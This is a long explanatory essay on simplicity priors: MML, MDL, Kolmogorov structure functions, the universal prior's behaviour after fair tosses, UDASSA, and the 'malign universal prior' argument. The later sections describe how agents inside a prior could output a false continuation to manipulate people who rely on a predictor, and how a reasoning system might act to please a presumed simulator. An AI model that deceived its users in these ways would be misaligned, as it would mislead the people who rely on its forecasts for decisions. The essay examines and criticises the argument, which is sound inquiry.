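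Minimum message length is explicitly Bayesian, so the length of the first part of the message is minus the logarithm of the hypothesis's prior probability. A bias can take any value between 0 and 1, and under a smooth prior each exact value has probability zero, which would make the message infinitely long. Lloyd Allison's note *On MML* (2011) explains that the method avoids this because we can measure data only to a limited accuracy and infer a parameter only to a limited precision. Each possible statement therefore covers a small range of values and has a positive probability.

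Allison adds that the method generally does more than pick the most probable hypothesis, because it also has to choose which hypotheses to distinguish and how precisely to state each one. The spacing of 0.0016 for the bent coin is one such choice. Much of the work after the original idea went into finding good spacings for complicated models and searching through the models.

Minimum description length puts less emphasis on prior beliefs. Mahon (2025), in *Local Compositional Complexity*, describes its philosophy as a search for efficient descriptions rather than for the true distribution behind the data. He illustrates it with clustering, in which a statistician replaces each data point with the centre of its group and then records the corrections. For points in a plane, at 32 bits per coordinate, each centre takes 64 bits. With 1,000 points, using eight groups instead of four adds 256 bits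 for the extra centres and 1,000 bits for the labels, which grow from two bits to three per point. The change is worthwhile only if it shortens the corrections by more than 1,256 bits in total. The statistician doesn't need to believe that the points came from eight sources.

### Kolmogorov's structure function

The bent coin's record seems to contain a small regular part, the bias, and a large random part. In Tallinn in 1973, Kolmogorov presented a way to separate the two for an individual string, without assuming that a random process produced it (Epstein 2024, *On Kolmogorov Structure Functions*). The model is a finite set of strings that includes the data. A two-part description first specifies the set and then specifies which member the data are. The second part's length in bits is the base-2 logarithm of the number of members. For each limit α on the set's complexity, the structure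 function gives the shortest possible length of the second part.

Describing the set of all million-bit strings takes about 30 bits, and picking out the bent coin's record from that set takes another million. Stating the number of heads takes at most 20 more bits and narrows the set to strings with exactly 700,000 heads. Picking out the record then takes about 881,280 bits.

After that, lengthening the first part no longer shortens the total description. Including the result of the first toss gives a smaller set, but it adds a bit to the first part to save a bit in the second. The curve falls by one bit for each bit added to the first part, until the set contains only the record itself.

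The end of the steep fall marks the boundary between regularity and noise. The model at this point is the minimal sufficient statistic, which *Approximation of the Two-Part MDL Code* defines as the simplest model that still allows the shortest total length. *Algorithmic Statistics* gives examples from ordinary statistics. For a known number of coin tosses, the number of 1s contains all the information in the tosses about the coin's bias. For data from a bell curve, the averages of the even-numbered and odd-numbered observations together contain all the information in the data about the curve's centre, but they are not minimal because the overall average is enough.

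*Kolmogorov's Structure Functions and Model Selection* proves that this kind of separation works for every individual string. Minimising the two-part length among models up to a given complexity always gives the best explanation within that class, not just with high probability. An algorithm can steadily approach the shortest two-part description by finding shorter and shorter ones, although it can't steadily approach the number that measures how well the model fits.

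Epstein points out a more serious difficulty with strings that contain little information about the halting sequence, the infinite list of which programs eventually stop. Ordinary records are presumably among them, since it is hard to see how an experiment would reveal much of that list. The structure functions of these strings are flat, which means roughly that very simple models already give the shortest total description, so more complex models bring no improvement. Epstein concludes that two-part descriptions are useful only if the models are restricted, as they are in minimum description length.

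The bent coin shows how a regularity can end up outside the model. Suppose we allow probability distributions as models, and choose one that treats every possible number of heads as equally probable and every order as equally probable given that number. This model does not include the bias of 0.7. In the second part of the description, the number of heads takes 20 bits and the order takes another 881,280, for a total of about 881,300. The total is almost exactly the same when the model includes the bias, so the bias has moved from the regular part of the description to the random part without making the whole longer.

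### Effective complexity and its missing unique value

In 1996, the physicists Murray Gell-Mann and Seth Lloyd proposed another measure of the regular part, called effective complexity. An investigator places the object in an ensemble, which is a set of similar objects with a probability for each, and measures the length of the shortest description of the ensemble's regularities. For the bent coin, the ensemble could contain all possible records of a million tosses, with probabilities given by a bias of 0.7. Describing it takes a few dozen bits. Effective complexity is low both for fair coin tosses, where K(x) is close to its maximum, and for a string of zeros, which fits the intuition that neither contains much structure.

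McAllister, who also denied that empirical data compress, argued in 2003 that effective complexity has no unique value, because an object has no unique set of relevant regularities. In his later example of sea levels, one investigator might count only the earth's ellipsoid as regular and treat everything else as noise. Another might include the variations due to uneven gravity, which would take a much longer description, and a third might add the tides. The heights alone do not determine which investigator is right. McAllister therefore preferred K(x) as a measure of information content.

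A defender of effective complexity can concede that its value is not unique and still find the measure useful. Once an investigator has chosen a theory, a purpose and the features that matter, the measure has, in principle, a single value for that context. This seems a fair answer, although it means the value depends on the investigator's choices as well as the data.

Mahon tries to recover some of that objectivity. Effective complexity generally requires someone to name the structured features at the start, but he first looks for the shortest description of all the data and only then divides it. A feature counts as present only if mentioning it shortens the whole description. He compares superfluous features to white stripes on a white horse. Saying the horse has them is not exactly false, but it lengthens the description needlessly. In physics, the same rule would determine how many digits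 of a gas's temperature to include in the description of its state.

The separation still depends partly on context. Mahon acknowledges that many types of model give short descriptions to some data that look random and meaningless to people. He therefore restricts the structured part to trees that join neighbouring pieces, as words form phrases, but he has no formal proof that the resulting score singles out readable messages. Measures designed for learners with limited computation separate regularities from unpredictable detail differently.

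A simplicity prior doesn't require a line between regularities and random detail, because it compares hypotheses by their total length. The bent coin's total is about 881,300 bits whether the probability 0.7 is counted in the regular part or the random part, so McAllister's objection doesn't affect the comparison with the fair coin.

### A run of heads after a million fair tosses

The hypotheses compared so far agree about the remaining noise. The universal prior also includes programs that reproduce all the noise up to now and then print something orderly. *Born probabilities vs. the universal prior*, a post on an online forum, bases an objection on these programs.

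In one thought experiment, an observer has tossed a quantum coin a million times and found that the results look fair. By the Born rule, which gives the probabilities of quantum measurements, every sequence of 1,000 further tosses should have a probability of 2^-1,000. But every program consistent with the results so far has to contain a description of the first million tosses, so only the additional bits affect which continuation is more probable under the universal prior. Continuing with 1,000 heads requires far fewer additional bits than continuing with 1,000 irregular results, so the run of heads should be more probable.

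The post goes further, claiming that a hundred or so simple programs should outweigh all the others combined, "no matter how many input bits we've already seen". If so, an experiment should reveal a preference for simple sequences, but tests of real quantum coins have found none.

The post is right that the run of heads gets extra probability. The following estimate of the amount is an original derivation that combines results from Hutter's *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (2007) with points from the discussion of a companion post. Let x be a record of n fair tosses, and consider the programs that copy x and then print heads forever. Such a program must contain the n results, a fixed number of bits of instructions, and the number n, so that the machine stops copying at the right point. The shortest such program therefore has about n + K(n) bits.

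The universal prior as a whole gives x a probability of about 2^-n. Dominance guarantees that the probability is not much lower, since the fair coin is one of the hypotheses in the mixture. Nor is it much higher if x comes from a random sequence in Martin-Löf's sense. According to Hutter and Muchnik, in *Universal Convergence of Semimeasures on Individual Random Sequences*, these are exactly the sequences on which the universal prior never exceeds the fair coin's probability by more than some fixed factor, and a fair coin produces one with probability 1. Leaving fixed factors aside, the share of the surviving weight that belongs to "heads from now on" is

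2^-(n + K(n)) / 2^-n = 2^-K(n)

For a million tosses, K(n) is at most about 30 bits, so the share is at least about one in a billion. A run of 1,000 heads then has a probability of roughly 10^-9 or more under the universal prior, compared with about 10^-301 for a fair coin.

The extra billionth matters only for events that are very improbable with a fair coin. Ten heads in a row have a probability of 1/1,024, and the programs that switch to heads increase this by about one part in a million. At around 30 heads, the fair coin and the switching programs contribute about equally to the probability. For longer runs, nearly all of it comes from the switching programs.

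### Why the total error is bounded

K(n) is the length of a program in a prefix code, so the Kraft inequality applies to it:

2^-K(1) + 2^-K(2) + 2^-K(3) + ... ≤ 1

Even if the student never stops tossing, the shares of the programs that are just about to switch to heads add up to at most 1, apart from the fixed factor. Each share moves the forecast for the next toss away from one half by half the share's size, so the shifts over all tosses add up to at most one half. Allowing other orderly continuations hardly changes the argument, because the part of the program that generates the continuation has its own prefix code, and the weights of all such parts also add up to at most 1.

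Programs that switched a few tosses ago and have been lucky since then need separate treatment. If a program switched to heads after toss m, each further head doubles its weight relative to the fair coin, and a single tail eliminates it. It needs about K(m) heads in a row to draw level. A fair coin produces such a run right after toss m with a probability of about 2^-K(m). By the same inequality, the expected number of these false alarms in an endless series of tosses is no more than about one. (This calculation is also original.)

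Solomonoff's theorem bounds the expected total of the squared errors for every program in the mixture. Hutter and Muchnik also show that the total is very unlikely to go far above its expected limit. If the fair coin starts with a weight of 2^-100, the probability that more than about 8,800 forecasts are off by 0.1 or more (for example, 0.6 instead of 0.5) is less than one in 20,000.

### Whether the effect fades

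Because the sum is finite, no fixed group of simple programs can stay ahead forever. At most 1,024 values of n can have K(n) of 10 bits or less, since each contributes at least 1/1,024 to a sum that cannot exceed 1. After the last of these values, the share stays below one in a thousand. The same argument applies to any other number of bits, so the share tends to zero.

The share does not fall smoothly, however. It rises again whenever n reaches a large number with a short description. Hutter found the same pattern for a sequence that has contained only 1s so far. After n 1s, the universal prior gives a probability of about 2^-K(n) that the next symbol is 0. For most n this is at most 1/n, but it is larger at n = 2^20 than at a typical n of about that size. The post's own example uses a round number, a million, which a program can state briefly as 10^6.

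Hutter admits that these spikes look odd but doesn't think they are completely absurd. People did expect software to fail on 1 January 2000, and the number of cells in an early embryo goes through the powers of two. He also notes that we often don't know when a sequence began. The student could count from the first toss, from the first page of the notebook or from the first coin anyone ever tossed. Averaging over the possible starting points smooths out the spikes.

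The argument about sunk descriptions failed because it treated the number of bits needed to describe a switch as constant. Under the companion post, *Born rule or universal prior?*, a commenter pointed out that a program has to specify when the switch happens, which takes about log n bits for a switch at step n. The reply was that K(n) bits, the length of the shortest description of n, are enough, and that K(n) can be tiny even when n is enormous. That is correct, but only finitely many numbers have descriptions below any given length.

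The commenter mentioned that hypotheses could contain a word for "now", as one way to keep the description length constant. The instruction "switch now" is always short. But it refers to a different toss each time someone uses it, so it stands for infinitely many hypotheses, one for each toss. They can't all have the same positive weight, because their weights would add up to infinity.

The defender of the argument withdrew it after more discussion. He had thought of the universal prior as a mixture of programs that each print one fixed infinite sequence. This leaves out the programs that keep copying their input. Those programs don't need to encode a stopping point, and together they produce the fair-coin distribution.

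In an earlier version, he granted that the next ten tosses would look fair but expected the next million to be much more compressible than fair tosses would be. Solomonoff's theorem does not settle this directly, because it concerns forecasts one toss ahead. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) calls the extension to several steps easy.

In 1962, David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a theorem about forecasts of the entire future. *Algorithmic randomness and the weak merging of computable probability measures* (Huttegger, Walsh and Zaffora Blando, 2025) presents it as the best-known result on the merging of opinions, the process by which forecasters with different starting beliefs come to agree as they see more data. Disagreement here is the largest difference between the probabilities that two forecasters give to any one event, including events that involve infinitely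 many tosses. Measured this way, the difference between a forecaster's probabilities and the true ones tends to zero with probability 1 if the forecaster gives probability zero only to events whose true probability is zero. *Merging and testing opinions* (2014) shows that this condition is also essentially necessary.

A mixture that includes the fair coin meets the theorem's condition because, by dominance, it gives positive probability to any event that has positive probability under the fair coin. The theorem therefore applies directly to a mixture of ordinary probability distributions, and the mixture's probability that the next million tosses have a description shorter than 900,000 bits also tends to zero. The semimeasures in Levin's class would need additional care.

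Part of the post's claim is still correct. The theorems show that differences between probabilities vanish, but the ratios need not approach 1. After any number of fair tosses, a sufficiently long run of heads is still far more probable under the universal prior than under the fair coin.

"With probability 1" also allows exceptions. Hutter and Muchnik construct a universal prior and a particular random sequence of coin tosses on which the forecasts never settle at one half. Together, such exceptions have probability zero, so the student has no practical reason to worry about them.

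### Whether an experiment could detect it

Suppose someone believed that nature really draws its sequences from the universal prior. An experimenter could test this by tossing a coin 1,000 more times after a million fair results and looking for an unbroken run of heads. If the prior, updated on the first million results, gives that run a probability of one in a billion, then both the belief and the Born rule imply that it will almost certainly not appear. Its absence would therefore be almost no evidence for either.

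Repeating the test gains little, because each repetition lengthens the record. Dominance also limits the total evidence from all the experiments. If the fair coin's initial weight is 2^-100, that evidence can never favour it over the mixture by more than 100 bits, however long the record becomes. The limit also covers experiments with new coins, as long as the forecaster remembers how earlier coins behaved.

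As the post says, the universal prior gives long strings of quantum tosses a probability "unimaginably close to zero", but the Born rule also gives any particular million tosses a probability of only 2^-1,000,000. There are so many possible records that every probability distribution must give nearly all of them a tiny probability. A test can only compare the probabilities that the prior and the Born rule give to a record, and dominance keeps these within a fixed factor of each other.

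One commenter observed that an experimenter who moves towards the fair coin after seeing evidence against the universal prior must have given the fair coin some probability beforehand. The experimenter's original beliefs were then a mixture of the universal prior and the fair coin. This mixture is itself a universal prior, so the experimenter would have updated within the theory.

A forecaster with the universal prior would probably react to a long run of heads much as a physicist would. If a million fair results were followed by 100 heads in a row, most physicists would suspect that the detector had jammed. Someone who gave 1,000 heads in a row a probability of 10^-301 would have to consider a jammed detector, a software fault and a practical joke almost as unlikely. One in a billion does not seem too high a probability for all the things that could make the results suddenly orderly.

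## Simple laws and the cost of locating an observer

Each fair quantum coin toss takes one bit to record, and no hypothesis that treats the tosses as random can shorten the record. If every possible sequence of results occurs somewhere, a complete description of the world doesn't have to state which one occurred, so it might seem to avoid those bits.

A program can print all the million-bit strings by counting in binary from zero to 2^1,000,000 − 1. It needs only an instruction to count and the number one million, whereas a typical string on the list takes about a million bits to describe. The list is simpler than almost any of its members because describing one member requires specifying which one it is.

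In Jorge Luis Borges's story "The Library of Babel", a library holds every possible book of 410 pages. One sentence describes the library. A typical book has about 1.3 million characters from an alphabet of 25 symbols, so it takes about 6.1 million bits. A librarian can't save space by giving the book's shelf number instead, because there are so many books that a typical shelf number is as long as the book. In general,

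K(part) ≤ K(whole) + K(address given the whole) + a constant

where the address is whatever information picks out the part.

### Tegmark's low-information universe

Tegmark (1996), in *Does the Universe in Fact Contain Almost No Information?*, applied this idea to the whole of physics. He assumed that the universe had a simple quantum state shortly after the big bang. The uncertainty principle rules out perfectly smooth matter, so this state was a superposition of many slightly different distributions. Gravity amplified the differences until the superposition contained very different worlds. The Earth formed here in one and a metre further north in another.

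Tegmark also assumed that the Schrödinger equation, which governs how quantum states change, always holds. On this view, which Hugh Everett developed into the many-worlds interpretation, every possible result of a measurement occurs, each in its own branch. Constant interaction with the environment (decoherence) keeps observers in one branch from seeing the others. A program could then compute the entire state from the initial state and the equation. It might take an extremely long time to run, but this wouldn't affect K, which measures only the program's length.

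In Tegmark's example, a physicist called Angélica measures the spins of n silver atoms, each equally likely to come out up or down, and writes the results as 1s and 0s. Afterwards the universe contains an Angélica for each of the 2^n possible records. Describing the whole state takes no more bits than before, but nearly every Angélica has a record that takes about n bits to describe. He thinks the positions of the stars are like her digits, in that they tell us about our branch rather than the universe as a whole.

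He concedes that the argument fails if measurements select one result, since each spin measurement would then add one bit to the universe's description. The simple initial state is also a conjecture. Tegmark later used similar reasoning to defend theories of many universes against the charge of wastefulness. For example, it takes about log n bits to specify one arbitrary whole number n, but a very short program lists all of them. *The Beginning and the End* (2013) criticises this defence.

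The astronomer Milan Ćirković (2001), in *Is the Universe Really So Simple?*, objects that the hypothesis needs the branches to be completely separate, because correlations between them could hold an enormous amount of information. This objection is weak if the law is deterministic. As Ćirković allows, the initial state and the law would then fix the correlations too, so the total information would hardly grow. His other main objection is that physics deals only with the information observers find in their own branch. This objection matters more here, because a forecaster also has to predict what one observer will see.

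### What it costs to find one observer

To predict what Angélica will see, a program has to compute the wave function, find her branch, and print what she sees there. Picking one branch out of 2^n takes n bits for a typical record, so the total is n bits plus a constant, as it is for a program that copies the record. Tegmark's universe therefore doesn't shorten the description of what she sees, and her forecast for the next atom is still one half.

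These n bits locate the observer among the branches if many-worlds is true, and record chance outcomes if measurements select a single result. Either way, each fair two-way outcome takes one bit to specify, so any preference between the two hypotheses must come from the lengths of their laws.

Specifying a position in space also takes bits. The observable universe contains roughly 10^80 particles, so picking out one of them takes 80 × log₂ 10, or about 266 bits. By the same counting argument, fewer than one particle in a thousand has a description more than ten bits shorter than that.

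An observer might take fewer bits to locate than a particle. If there are 10^11 galaxies with 10^11 stars each, as Tegmark roughly estimates, specifying one star takes 73 bits, and specifying one of eight billion people on its planet takes 33 more, for a total of 106. But the program would also need rules for recognising stars and people and for turning what a person sees into a string of bits, and nobody knows how long those rules are.

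These addresses add relatively little to the total log loss of an observer with plenty of data. By dominance, a 266-bit address adds at most 266 bits. Two rival laws that put the observer in the same place need the same address, so it doesn't affect the comparison between them. The address does affect the comparison if the hypotheses disagree about how many observers there are, or if the observer doesn't know which of several people they are.

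### UDASSA

A proposal called UDASSA uses the length of addresses to answer such questions. The name combines "universal distribution", another term for the universal prior, with "absolute self-selection assumption". Wei Dai, a computer engineer, proposed it on his mailing list in the late 1990s and has since rejected it. Hal Finney, a cryptographer, and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, later wrote short accounts of it.

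UDASSA assigns probabilities to observer-moments, brief stretches of one observer's experience. Each gets the weight that the universal prior gives to a description of it. Its supporters usually suppose that the shortest programs have two parts, one that generates a world and one that locates the observer-moment and reads it off. The weight is then about

2^-(length of the world's description + length of the address)

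Suppose a fair coin determines how many identical people wake up. If it lands heads, one person wakes in room 0. If it lands tails, one wakes in room 0 and another in room 1. If the two worlds have descriptions of equal length and all three addresses are equally long, each of the three situations gets the same probability. Someone who wakes up should therefore give heads a probability of one third.

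The proposal is most useful when the number of observers is infinite. If tails created infinitely many identical people, a rule that counted every possible observer equally would make tails certain but could not divide the probability equally among them. Addresses avoid this because most room numbers have long descriptions, and the Kraft inequality keeps the total weight of all the rooms at or below 1. Some supporters also hope that long addresses will make it improbable that we are Boltzmann brains, which form by chance fluctuations in a very old universe and immediately fall apart.

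The same feature makes UDASSA hard to believe when the number of people is finite. Imagine a million identical people behind numbered doors. If the address of room 1 takes 5 bits and that of a typical room near the end takes 30, then under UDASSA each person should think they are about 34 million times as likely to be in room 1 as in that other room. Yet the occupants are equally real and have had exactly the same experiences.

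Suppose two copies of a person wake in rooms 1 and 2, and the address of room 2 is one bit longer than that of room 1. Each copy gives room 1 a probability of two thirds. Each should then accept a bet that wins $40 in room 1 and loses $60 in room 2, because the expected gain is $6.67. Both accept, and together they lose $20 every time.

A defender could reply that the length of a real address doesn't depend on the door number. The program could state how many rooms there are and then use 20 bits for any of the million doors, which would treat the occupants alike. But nobody knows what the shortest address is, and the answer depends on it. If the program instead picks a random occupant of whichever world it generates, the two people in the tails world share that world's half of the probability, and the probability of heads rises from one third back to one half. The answer also depends on the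 chosen universal computer.

Christiano applied UDASSA to a simulated person whose computer splits into two computers, each half as thick. He reasoned that each layer of the original already had its own address, so separating the layers would not change the person's total weight. It is unclear why the shortest addresses should refer to layers of atoms instead of computers. If they do, a simulated person should pay to run on thicker wires, even though they would not feel any difference.

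Anyone who applies the universal prior to their own observations has to count the length of addresses, but it is much less clear that we can work out what the addresses imply. One of the questions Dai could not answer in *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction* is what the theory implies about the simulation argument, which holds that we may well be living in a computer simulation.

### Agents inside the universal prior

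Simulations are central to a more alarming argument about addresses. *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* recounts that Christiano argued in a 2016 blog post that the universal prior may be "malign". The argument, which has had many replies, concerns people who use the prior to make important decisions. In an example from *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them*, people feed a predictor the bits from a sensor and ask what comes next. The next bits will come from a person who thinks for a year in a sealed room, so an accurate forecast would provide the results of that thinking in advance.

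The honest program for this task computes our world and reads the sensor. A rival program computes a different, simpler world in which a civilisation evolves. Its members realise that their world might be a program in somebody's prior, so they work out where the program's output comes from and write the sensor's data there. They can calculate the data by simulating our world, so the program doesn't have to contain them. At the crucial moment they write a false continuation that will lead the people using the prior to do what the civilisation wants. If this program is shorter than the honest one, the prior gives it more weight, and past data can't favour the honest program because both programs output the same data up to that moment.

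The program's weight is part of the definition of the universal prior, so it would affect anyone who correctly calculated the prior's forecasts, even if nobody built this world or ran the program.

The argument works only if some very short programs produce intelligent life. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, a post by Mark Xu that restates the argument, gives Conway's Game of Life as an example of a simple world with rich behaviour. In this grid of cells, a live cell survives if it has two or three live neighbours, and a dead cell comes alive if it has exactly three. Eighteen bits are enough to specify this rule among all the rules that depend only on a cell's own state and its number of live neighbours.

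The Game of Life can run any computation, so some starting patterns would contain intelligent agents. For the malign argument to work, such a pattern must also have a short description. Our own world suggests that simple laws can lead to life, but we don't know how many bits its starting state takes. If life appears only at a very late and unremarkable moment, the program may also need many bits to specify when to read the output.

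### Whether the agents would try, and could succeed

The civilisation must also care about what happens in worlds it can never visit. In a discussion under *Response to what does the universal prior actually look like*, Christiano answers that it would need to use only a tiny fraction of its resources. It could even make the attempt with a probability of only 1 per cent, and specifying that outcome would add only about 7 bits to the program. His critic replies that an agent who values something slightly doesn't normally decide at random whether to act as if nothing else mattered. Each such step may add only a few bits, but together the steps describe agents who no longer behave sensibly by their own standards.

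A harder problem is that the agents can't see how their world connects to the program's output. The critic imagines a machine with 80 instructions, each of which writes a 0, a 1 or nothing. There are 3^80 possible output rules, so identifying the right one takes about 127 bits. If nothing inside the world gives any information about the rule, the agents can only guess, however intelligent they are.

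Christiano accepts the limit but denies that it protects the honest program. Most output rules produce meaningless output, so the agents can ignore those and target many of the remaining rules at once, for example by running physics experiments at unprecedented energies, arranging star-sized clumps of matter in a pattern, or building a quadrillion cameras. The honest program also needs a special output rule, because the laws of physics don't single out one camera on Earth. The comparison therefore depends on whether short rules more often read the camera or something a determined civilisation can control.

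This is the right comparison, but it doesn't settle the argument. Christiano believes it favors the agents by a huge margin, although he grants that the camera has the advantage of existing earlier in history, when there are fewer other things to read. He gives no calculation, and it is hard to see how anyone could, because nobody has written down either program.

### Whether a malign address is shorter

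*Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* sets out the comparison in terms of description length. Its author calls the world of the people who use the prior Predictoria and the world of the agents Adversaria. The post quotes Dai, who assumes for simplicity that both have the same laws, P. The lengths are then

- Honest program: K(P) + K(Predictoria's start given P) + address of the planet
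- Malign program: K(P) + K(Adversaria's start given P) + address of a simulation

Adversaria's computers and plans add nothing to the description's length, because they develop from its starting state without further instructions. If the starting states and the addresses are about equally long, each simulation has about the same weight as the real planet. Dai concludes that a trillion simulations would together far outweigh it.

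However, adding simulations can't increase the weight without limit. By the Kraft inequality, the weights of all the addresses in Adversaria add up to at most 1, so telling a trillion equally prominent simulations apart takes about 40 bits each. Building more helps only by raising the share of addresses that lead to a simulation of the right planet. This share can't exceed 1, so the most the agents can save is the length of the honest address.

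Suppose the honest address takes 106 bits, the earlier figure for one person, and one address in a thousand in Adversaria leads to a suitable simulation. The malign program then saves about 96 bits. If the agents divide their efforts equally among a million targets, the saving falls to about 76 bits. That saving disappears if Adversaria's laws and starting state take 76 bits more to describe than ours.

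The honest address is long partly because the universal prior has no built-in assumption that somebody is using it. A stream of data could equally well come from the inside of a star or from a cloud of dust, so the honest program needs bits to locate a sensor that someone relies on. Adversaria's agents simulate only the places where important decisions happen, so their program doesn't need those bits. An honest program could search its own world for such places, but it would need a compact definition of an important decision.

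*Changing my mind* compares this to an argument for God's existence that starts from surprise at being a thinking creature and not a rock. People aren't normally surprised that a forecaster can think. Someone using the prior could supply that fact at the start, which should shorten the honest address, but it isn't obvious how to write it into a program.

### Limits on the damage

Even if all of this works, dominance limits the mixture's extra log loss to roughly the length of the honest program in bits. A malign program also loses its influence once its continuation fails to match the data.

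The agents have to choose when to interfere. The post's author argues that they would choose moments with short descriptions, which eventually become rare. The threat should therefore fade, as does the threat from programs that predict a sudden run of heads. Dai points out that the agents could keep restarting simulations from an untouched copy, which would keep their numbers up for a long time. The author agrees that the decline could be slow.

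A limit on total loss is only partly reassuring, because it bounds the prediction error in bits, not the harm that errors cause. Agents who forecast accurately for years and lie once, about the year's thinking in the sealed room, might cause little log loss and a great deal of harm. One commenter on *Changing my mind* makes this point against another, who thinks the error bounds are enough protection.

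Adversaria needs a great deal of computing power to simulate us, and civilisations in other simple worlds may be trying to influence the same forecasts. It would have to bargain or compete with them, but it couldn't calculate exactly what they would do, because no computable world contains a machine that can compute the universal prior. Christiano expects the competitors to strike bargains early to avoid wasting resources.

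### Computation and practical learners

The universal prior weights programs by length and ignores running time. A program may simulate a civilisation that evolves over billions of years and then simulates another world, without any reduction in its weight. No physical learner has enough computing power to run such programs. A commenter on *Changing my mind* therefore suggests using only programs of at most N bits that finish within T steps, with equal probability for each. The mixture's extra loss relative to any predictor within those limits is still bounded.

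A realistic time limit would exclude Adversaria, but another commenter replies that it would also exclude an exact simulation of our own universe. The remaining programs would approximate the universe, as most of science does. The same commenter also worries that the most successful of these programs might itself be a learning algorithm, with its own prior and perhaps its own goals. The first commenter doubts this, because a program that predicts the data directly should be shorter than a general learner that has to find that program and run it. That seems right for simple data, but if the world is complicated enough, a general learner may be shorter than a description of the world.

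*Changing my mind* guesses that the universal prior is probably not malign in practice and leaves open whether the question matters for real AI systems. Neither side of these exchanges offers an experiment on a working learner. *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument* argues that the argument does not need the universal prior. A system that can reason about its own situation might come to believe that it is in a simulation and act to please whoever runs it. If so, limiting the running time of its hypotheses would not help, because it could reach that belief by abstract argument without simulating anyone.

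## Arguments for giving simple hypotheses more weight

Incompressible detail cancels out of comparisons between hypotheses that treat it alike, so it doesn't refute a simplicity prior. But that alone is no reason to adopt one. Defenders of simplicity priors have appealed to arithmetic, indifference between programs, the guarantee that comes from dominance, and the theory of machine learning.

### Probabilities that have to sum to 1

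In the forum discussion *New Philosophical Work on Solomonoff Induction*, someone asks why complex hypotheses should be less likely to be true than simple ones. A commenter replies with an argument that applies to any measure of complexity that gives each hypothesis a positive whole number. If p(n) is the total probability of all hypotheses with complexity n, the sum p(1) + p(2) + p(3) + ... can't exceed 1, so p(n) must tend to zero as n grows.

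So if a hypothesis has a probability of 1 in 1,000, at most 999 other hypotheses can be at least as probable. If each level of complexity contains only finitely many hypotheses, every hypothesis beyond some level is less probable than this one.

Probabilities that sum to 1 can decline with hypothesis length at different rates. Suppose the 2^n hypotheses of n bits share a total probability p(n) equally. If p(n) is 1/(n(n + 1)), the totals sum to 1, and a hypothesis of 110 bits is about 1,200 times less probable than one of 100 bits. If p(n) is 2^-n, the totals also sum to 1, but the longer hypothesis is about a million times less probable. A scientist using the second prior needs roughly twice as much evidence, measured in bits, to accept the longer hypothesis than one using the first.

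The arithmetic also doesn't determine which of two particular hypotheses is more probable. As the commenter notes, some very complex hypotheses could still have high probabilities. A prior could give 0.9 to one hypothesis of a million bits and divide the remaining 0.1 among all the others. It could even give longer hypotheses more probability than shorter ones up to a million bits, and start to decline only after that. Someone with this prior would favour the longer theory in almost every dispute that scientists have, without breaking any rule of probability.

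This argument makes no claim about the world, so incompressible detail doesn't weaken it. It would hold equally well if everything we observed were the results of coin tosses. For the same reason, it gives little support to the simplicity priors that people use, since it would work just as well if we measured complexity by the number of letters in an English statement of the hypothesis.

### Indifference between program inputs

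The principle of indifference gives equal probabilities to alternatives that are alike in the relevant respect. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz defends a version of it in *Simplicity and indifference*. If we know only that the gardener, the butler or the cook committed a murder, it would be unreasonable to feel confident that the gardener did it.

It is hard to say which respect is relevant. In an example from Bas van Fraassen, a factory makes cubes with sides of up to 2 cm. If we treat all lengths alike, the probability that the next cube has a side shorter than 1 cm is 1/2. But such a cube has a volume below 1 cubic centimetre, and the possible volumes go up to 8, so if we treat all volumes alike, the probability is 1/8.

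Applying the principle directly to observations makes learning impossible. Suppose there are 1,000 ravens, each black or white, and the first 100 we see are black. There are 2^900 ways to colour the rest. If all are equally probable, the probability that every raven is black is about 10^-271, and the next raven is as likely to be white as black. This amounts to assuming from the start that each raven's colour is decided by the toss of a fair coin.

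Solomonoff's prior applies the principle of indifference to the inputs of a universal computer, as if each bit were chosen by flipping a fair coin. Any particular short program is then more likely to come up than any particular long one, so the prior favors short programs without a separate assumption that simplicity is more likely.

This version allows learning. Suppose one 20-bit program prints "black" forever, and another 20-bit instruction makes the machine copy the rest of its input as a list of colours. The all-black program and the lists as a group start with equal weight. After 100 black ravens, the program still fits, but only a fraction 2^-100 of the lists do. "All ravens are black" is now about 10^30 times as probable as "the colours are patternless". If the ravens had come in an irregular mixture of colours, the all-black program would have been ruled out and some of the lists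 would still fit. Incompressible detail therefore does not undermine this argument either.

Conversely, Schwarz also argues that anyone who explains induction in roughly Solomonoff's way should accept some principle of indifference. If every hypothesis of a given complexity is more probable than every hypothesis one step more complex, equally complex hypotheses can't differ much in probability, and with the weights 2^-K they can't differ at all.

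Schwarz applies the principle only to hypotheses that specify a complete stream of data. This is his reply to the objection that "it is windy and sunny" is as simple as "it is windy or sunny" but less probable. To extend the principle to vaguer statements, he counts the complete hypotheses that entail each statement and adds up their complexities. This doesn't work as it stands, because infinitely many programs make tomorrow windy and infinitely many don't. He would need to limit the programs' length or find some other way to compare infinite sets.

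A deeper problem is that universal priors face the same difficulty as the cube factory. A universal computer is one way of matching inputs to outputs, much as length and volume are two ways of labelling cubes. Sterkenburg points out that the input doesn't have to come from a fair coin. With a suitable choice of machines, a coin that lands heads nine times in ten gives exactly the same family of universal priors. But with that coin, an input of ten heads has a probability of about 0.35 and one of ten tails has a probability of 10^-10, although both are ten bits long. The family of priors therefore has no special connection with treating inputs alike or with program length.

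Schwarz accepts that his argument needs a privileged language for measuring simplicity and admits that he doesn't know how to define it. He adds that everyone has this problem, because anyone who generalises from observed emeralds to all emeralds has to favour "green" over more contrived predicates. That is a fair reply to critics who single out Solomonoff, but the appeal to indifference still depends on the choice of language, which indifference can't determine.

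### What produces the guarantee of success

The most ambitious argument relies on dominance, meaning that the universal prior loses at most a constant number of bits more than any computable hypothesis. The prior therefore eventually predicts well wherever some computable hypothesis does. In *Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor*, Sterkenburg (2016) reconstructs an argument he finds suggested in many writings on the subject: Solomonoff's predictors prefer simplicity and are provably reliable, so a preference for simplicity leads to the truth.

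Incompressible detail doesn't weaken the claim about reliability. Even the true hypothesis loses one bit per fair coin toss, and the guarantee is only that predictions from a simplicity prior will do nearly as well.

Sterkenburg argues that the proof of reliability does not justify giving simple hypotheses more weight, because it works for any countable list that includes the true hypothesis and for any positive weights, whether or not they favour short descriptions. In Solomonoff's case, the list contains every hypothesis whose probabilities a computer can at least approximate from below. Sterkenburg concludes that the argument shows only that predictors assuming the data come from a source of this kind are reliable if the data do come from one.

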